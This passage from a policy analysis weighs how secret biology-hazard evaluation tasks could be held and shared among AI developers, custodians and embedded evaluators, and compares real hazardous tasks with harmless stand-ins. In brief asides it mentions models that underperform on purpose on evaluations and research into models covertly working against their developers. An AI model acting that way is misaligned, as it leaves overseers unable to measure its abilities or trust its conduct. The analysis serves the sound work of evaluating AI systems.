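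The rules are probably strict because the participants include American and Chinese organisations, few of which could lawfully or comfortably exchange hazardous biology tasks with each other. Companies within one country might accept looser terms.

### Four ways to hold the tasks

For a block that developers do share, the custody arrangement determines who can read what:

| Arrangement | Who can read the tasks | Who can read the solutions | Outside access to the unreleased model |
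|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer keeps a copy | Staff at every developer | Staff at every developer, if they grade | None |
| A custodian tests through an interface | The custodian, and each developer through its logs | The custodian | Remote access |
| Evaluators work inside the developer | The evaluators, and any staff who observe them or read the logs | The evaluators | On-site access |
| Tasks and model meet in a sealed environment | The custodian | The custodian | None beyond the agreed results |

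#### Every developer keeps a copy

Developers prefer to run tests themselves. Ho and Berg suggest this is because working with an outside tester takes coordination, and a company may see little reason to delegate something it can do in-house. When a developer runs the tests, no outsider needs access to an unreleased model, and the developer can run the anchors in the same setup as its own tasks.

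Each additional copy increases the chance of a leak. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each copy has a 3% chance of leaking in a year, and that leaks at different companies are independent. The chance of a leak within three years is then 9% with one copy and 37% with five. Because of this added risk, the arrangement suits tasks that would do little harm if they leaked.

An outsider also can't check how a developer ran the anchors, whether it reported every attempt, or whether staff had trained a model on similar tasks. This is a practical concern because developers have an incentive to report low hazard scores.

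#### A custodian tests through an interface

In this arrangement, the custodian sends the tasks to the developer's model over a network, collects the answers and grades them. SecureBio has tested unreleased models this way. In one assessment, it had access to two pre-release versions of a model and ran four question-and-answer tests on the newer one, which scored higher on VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested.

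The developer never receives the solutions, but the task text and the model's answers pass through its computers. A custodian of hazardous tasks would have even more reason than ARC Prize to insist that the developer keep no logs, but would find it hard to verify that none were kept.

The custodian also needs a version of the model without its safeguards, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Developers may hesitate to give an outside organisation remote access to it, because anyone who stole the login could misuse the model in the ways the safeguards are meant to prevent.

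Secret solutions are harder to correct. SecureBio noticed that AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key on a few VCT questions, and it could not always assume that the key was right. Developers' staff can find such errors if they can see the solutions. A custodian that withholds the solutions has to pay for more expert review.

#### Evaluators work inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that staff from METR had begun to receive this access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators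 to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The same reasoning would apply to a custodian that saw every anchor result and published only the link.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of the four assessments tests biology capabilities.

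Critics think OpenAI's programme falls short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they lack employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

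An anchor run needs much less access than an investigation of a company's safety culture. The evaluators need the model, enough computing power, and proof that the version they test is the one the developer tested on its own suite, but they don't need to read staff messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI has the right to withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual-property reasons. A similar clause could matter more in an anchor run, because an evaluator who can't see the developer's scaffold can't tell how much of the score on the developer's own suite comes from it.

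Companies also want to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors, and this conflicts directly with the purpose of an anchor block. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described two measures under discussion in October:

- Employees of the company would observe the evaluators as they work. They could then read the anchor tasks on the evaluators' screens.
- An evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a rule would presumably apply to individuals. Separate teams would have to run the anchors at each company, and any difference in how they worked would affect the link.

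The same rules would prevent an evaluator from running a sample of one developer's own tasks on the other developer's model, which is one of the best checks on a link. The first developer would see this as handing its private tests to a rival.

Publication is also disputed. Reuters reported seeing a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A developer could argue that its score on secret anchors is confidential. If it could do so after seeing the score, published comparisons would tend to omit embarrassing results, so it has to consent to publication before the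 run.

Despite these problems, working on site may be safer than testing over a network. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper access under stronger security controls. An evaluator could bring the tasks on an encrypted machine, run them on a copy of the model with logging switched off, and take the machine away afterwards. The developer would still control the building, the network and the computers that run the model.

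#### Tasks and model meet in a sealed environment

Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. In principle, this would let a custodian and a developer run a test without either seeing the other's secrets:

1. The custodian encrypts the tasks, the solutions and the grading program. The developer encrypts the model.
2. Both sides inspect the software that will run the test. The processor then issues a signed report that exactly this software is running.
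3. Each side checks the report and releases its decryption key to the sealed environment.
4. The model attempts the anchors and the grading program marks the answers, all inside the environment.
5. Only the results that both sides agreed on leave the environment, and it erases everything else.

If the output is the number of tasks solved out of 30, the developer learns almost nothing about the tasks. The signed report can also include a digital fingerprint of the model, which would let the analyst confirm that the developer ran the same version on its own suite.

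The drawback is that nobody can read the transcripts. If a model fails an anchor, the custodian can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge, refused, underperformed on purpose or hit a software fault. A grading program could label refusals and crashes, but leaked anchors would be harder to find because nobody could read unexpected results closely. A flaw in the hardware or the inspected software could also expose the tasks, the model or both.

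The arrangement is easiest for short questions. Long agentic tasks need software tools inside the environment, and long-form answers need an AI grader there too. The largest models also run on many processors, and the environment would have to cover all of them. No published trial appears to have combined an unreleased frontier model with hazardous tasks in this way. Developers and custodians could start with harmless tasks and a downloadable model, so that a failure would do little damage.

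### Who could act as custodian

A government institute fits the Forum's tiers best, since Tier 3 allows disclosure to relevant government agencies. Governments also have experience storing secret material and vetting staff. However, the British institute is reluctant to mandate requirements and the American centre has no permanent leader, so neither is likely to set up a shared block soon.

Past government testing has also not always helped outsiders compare models. Ho and Berg mention a May 2024 evaluation of five models by the British institute and several RAND Corporation analyses that covered more than 30 models in total. Some of these reports did not name the models. A custodian could use such data to link developers' suites privately, but outsiders could not check the result.

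Governments already rely on independent evaluators for part of this work. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio had a contract with the American centre for biology research and took part in another contract to deliver biology evaluations to the EU's AI Office. An independent body may find it easier than a government to test models from several countries.

A test maker's independence is limited when the companies being tested are also its customers. SecureBio licenses its tests to AI developers and has received grants from the Frontier Model Forum. It discloses its funding, accepts no money that depends on results, and lets no developer control its research. It also has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which makes it less dependent on the companies.

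SecureBio's work on safeguards creates a less obvious conflict. Mueller and Donoughe write that the organization gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data, and that several frontier models used this material. If the same experts choose both the filter topics and the anchors, the filters may fit the anchors unusually well. The models would then look safer on the anchors than they are on hazardous topics the experts overlooked. Having separate teams choose the topics and the anchors would reduce the problem, though the teams might still share a view of the threat.

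An industry consortium could also take on the role. The Forum has already named itself as a possible channel for sharing private datasets, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI plan a standards body of their own. Evaluators have their own body, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members wrote a common standard for independent testing that SecureBio follows. A body run by developers would give the companies being tested control of the tasks, so it would need a custodian whose staff don't answer to its members.

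A consortium could reduce that difficulty by splitting up the knowledge. Suppose five developers each contribute six anchors to a block of 30, and only the custodian sees all of them, so no developer learns any new hazardous content. The custodian leaves out each developer's own contributions when it tests that developer's models, so any two developers have 18 anchors in common. With one attempt per anchor, the sampling error of a direct comparison between their models rises from 0.52 to 0.67 logits. Repeated attempts would largely offset this increase. The custodian would have to check that developers did not contribute tasks that are unusually hard for their rivals' models.

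All of these bodies face limits on what they can share across national borders. SecureBio says it follows export-control law on the advice of lawyers, and the NTI group refuses to exchange "technical data or technology". Neither explains which test questions the law would cover. Competition between companies also limits sharing, but the limits these organisations describe come from contracts and trade secrets, not competition law.

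National borders are less of a problem for models that anyone can download. A custodian in Britain or the United States could run its anchor tasks on a downloadable Chinese model without sending a task abroad or asking for access. In June 2025 Ho and Berg found no published information on whether the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested for biological risks. A custodian could place these developers' downloadable models on the common scale without their help, but it could not link any private test suites they may have to that scale.

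### Real tasks or harmless stand-ins

These arrangements would be simpler if the anchor tasks were harmless. A custodian could replace questions about dangerous pathogens with questions that need the same skills but concern safe organisms. However, the tasks that best represent the danger are the riskiest to share, so safer substitutes may not represent it well.

The argument for using real tasks is that developers and regulators want to know about the hazard, and a stand-in measures something else. Ho and Berg's review shows how much the two can differ. The WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz, perhaps because researchers wrote them to study how to make models forget hazardous knowledge. In ProtocolQA, models must spot errors that researchers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative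 than either, because it targets the practical knowledge that matters for making viruses.

Safeguards strengthen this argument. Suppose Models 1 and 2 each solve 50% of a set of harmless stand-ins, and developer 1 has filtered hazardous virology out of its training data. On real hazardous tasks, Model 2 still solves 50%, but Model 1 solves only 27%. The stand-ins would show no difference between the models, although they differ by a full logit on the hazardous tasks. If the anchor block consisted of stand-ins, developer 1 would get no credit for filtering, which is one of the most direct safety measures a developer can take. Developers have used SecureBio's filter material for several frontier models, so gaps like this may already exist.

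The case for using harmless tasks instead is that much of the skill needed for dangerous work is ordinary laboratory skill. SecureBio argues that the troubleshooting advice tested by the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) applies to benign and worrying methods alike. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that appeared with the test, also considers VCT a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. If that is right, a model's lead on safe laboratory problems should be close to its lead on dangerous ones. Many more experts could review harmless tasks, which would also be easier to replace after a leak and to send abroad. A leaked hazardous task could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas a poor harmless substitute would at worst produce a misleading comparison, which other evidence might correct.

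Harmless tasks also have a statistical advantage, because a custodian can run more of them. With five attempts per task and the same 0.4-logit variation between tasks as before, comparing two models on 20 hazardous tasks gives a typical error of 0.30 logits. Using 100 harmless tasks reduces this to 0.13, but adds bias if the gap between the models is different on harmless tasks than on hazardous ones. The harmless tasks are therefore more accurate unless that difference exceeds about 0.27 logits, or 7 percentage points near a 50% success rate. Model 1's filtered training data would produce a difference almost four times as large. For two models with similar training data and safeguards, the difference might be well below 0.27 logits.

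Nobody has published a measurement of this difference for hazard suites. A custodian could make one by running both sets of tasks on the same two models, in the most secure arrangement available. With five attempts per task, the measurement would have an error of about 0.32 logits, larger than the 0.27-logit difference it has to detect. Fifty attempts per task would reduce the error to 0.14 logits without adding any hazardous tasks.

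The relationship between stand-in and real-task scores may differ by developer, so the custodian would have to measure it again whenever a company changed its filtering or safety training. It could do this with a block made up mostly of stand-ins that every developer runs, plus a few real tasks that only the custodian handles. If a new model did much worse on the real tasks than its stand-in score predicted, the custodian would report separate comparisons for the two kinds of task, as it would for blocks that mix short and long tasks.
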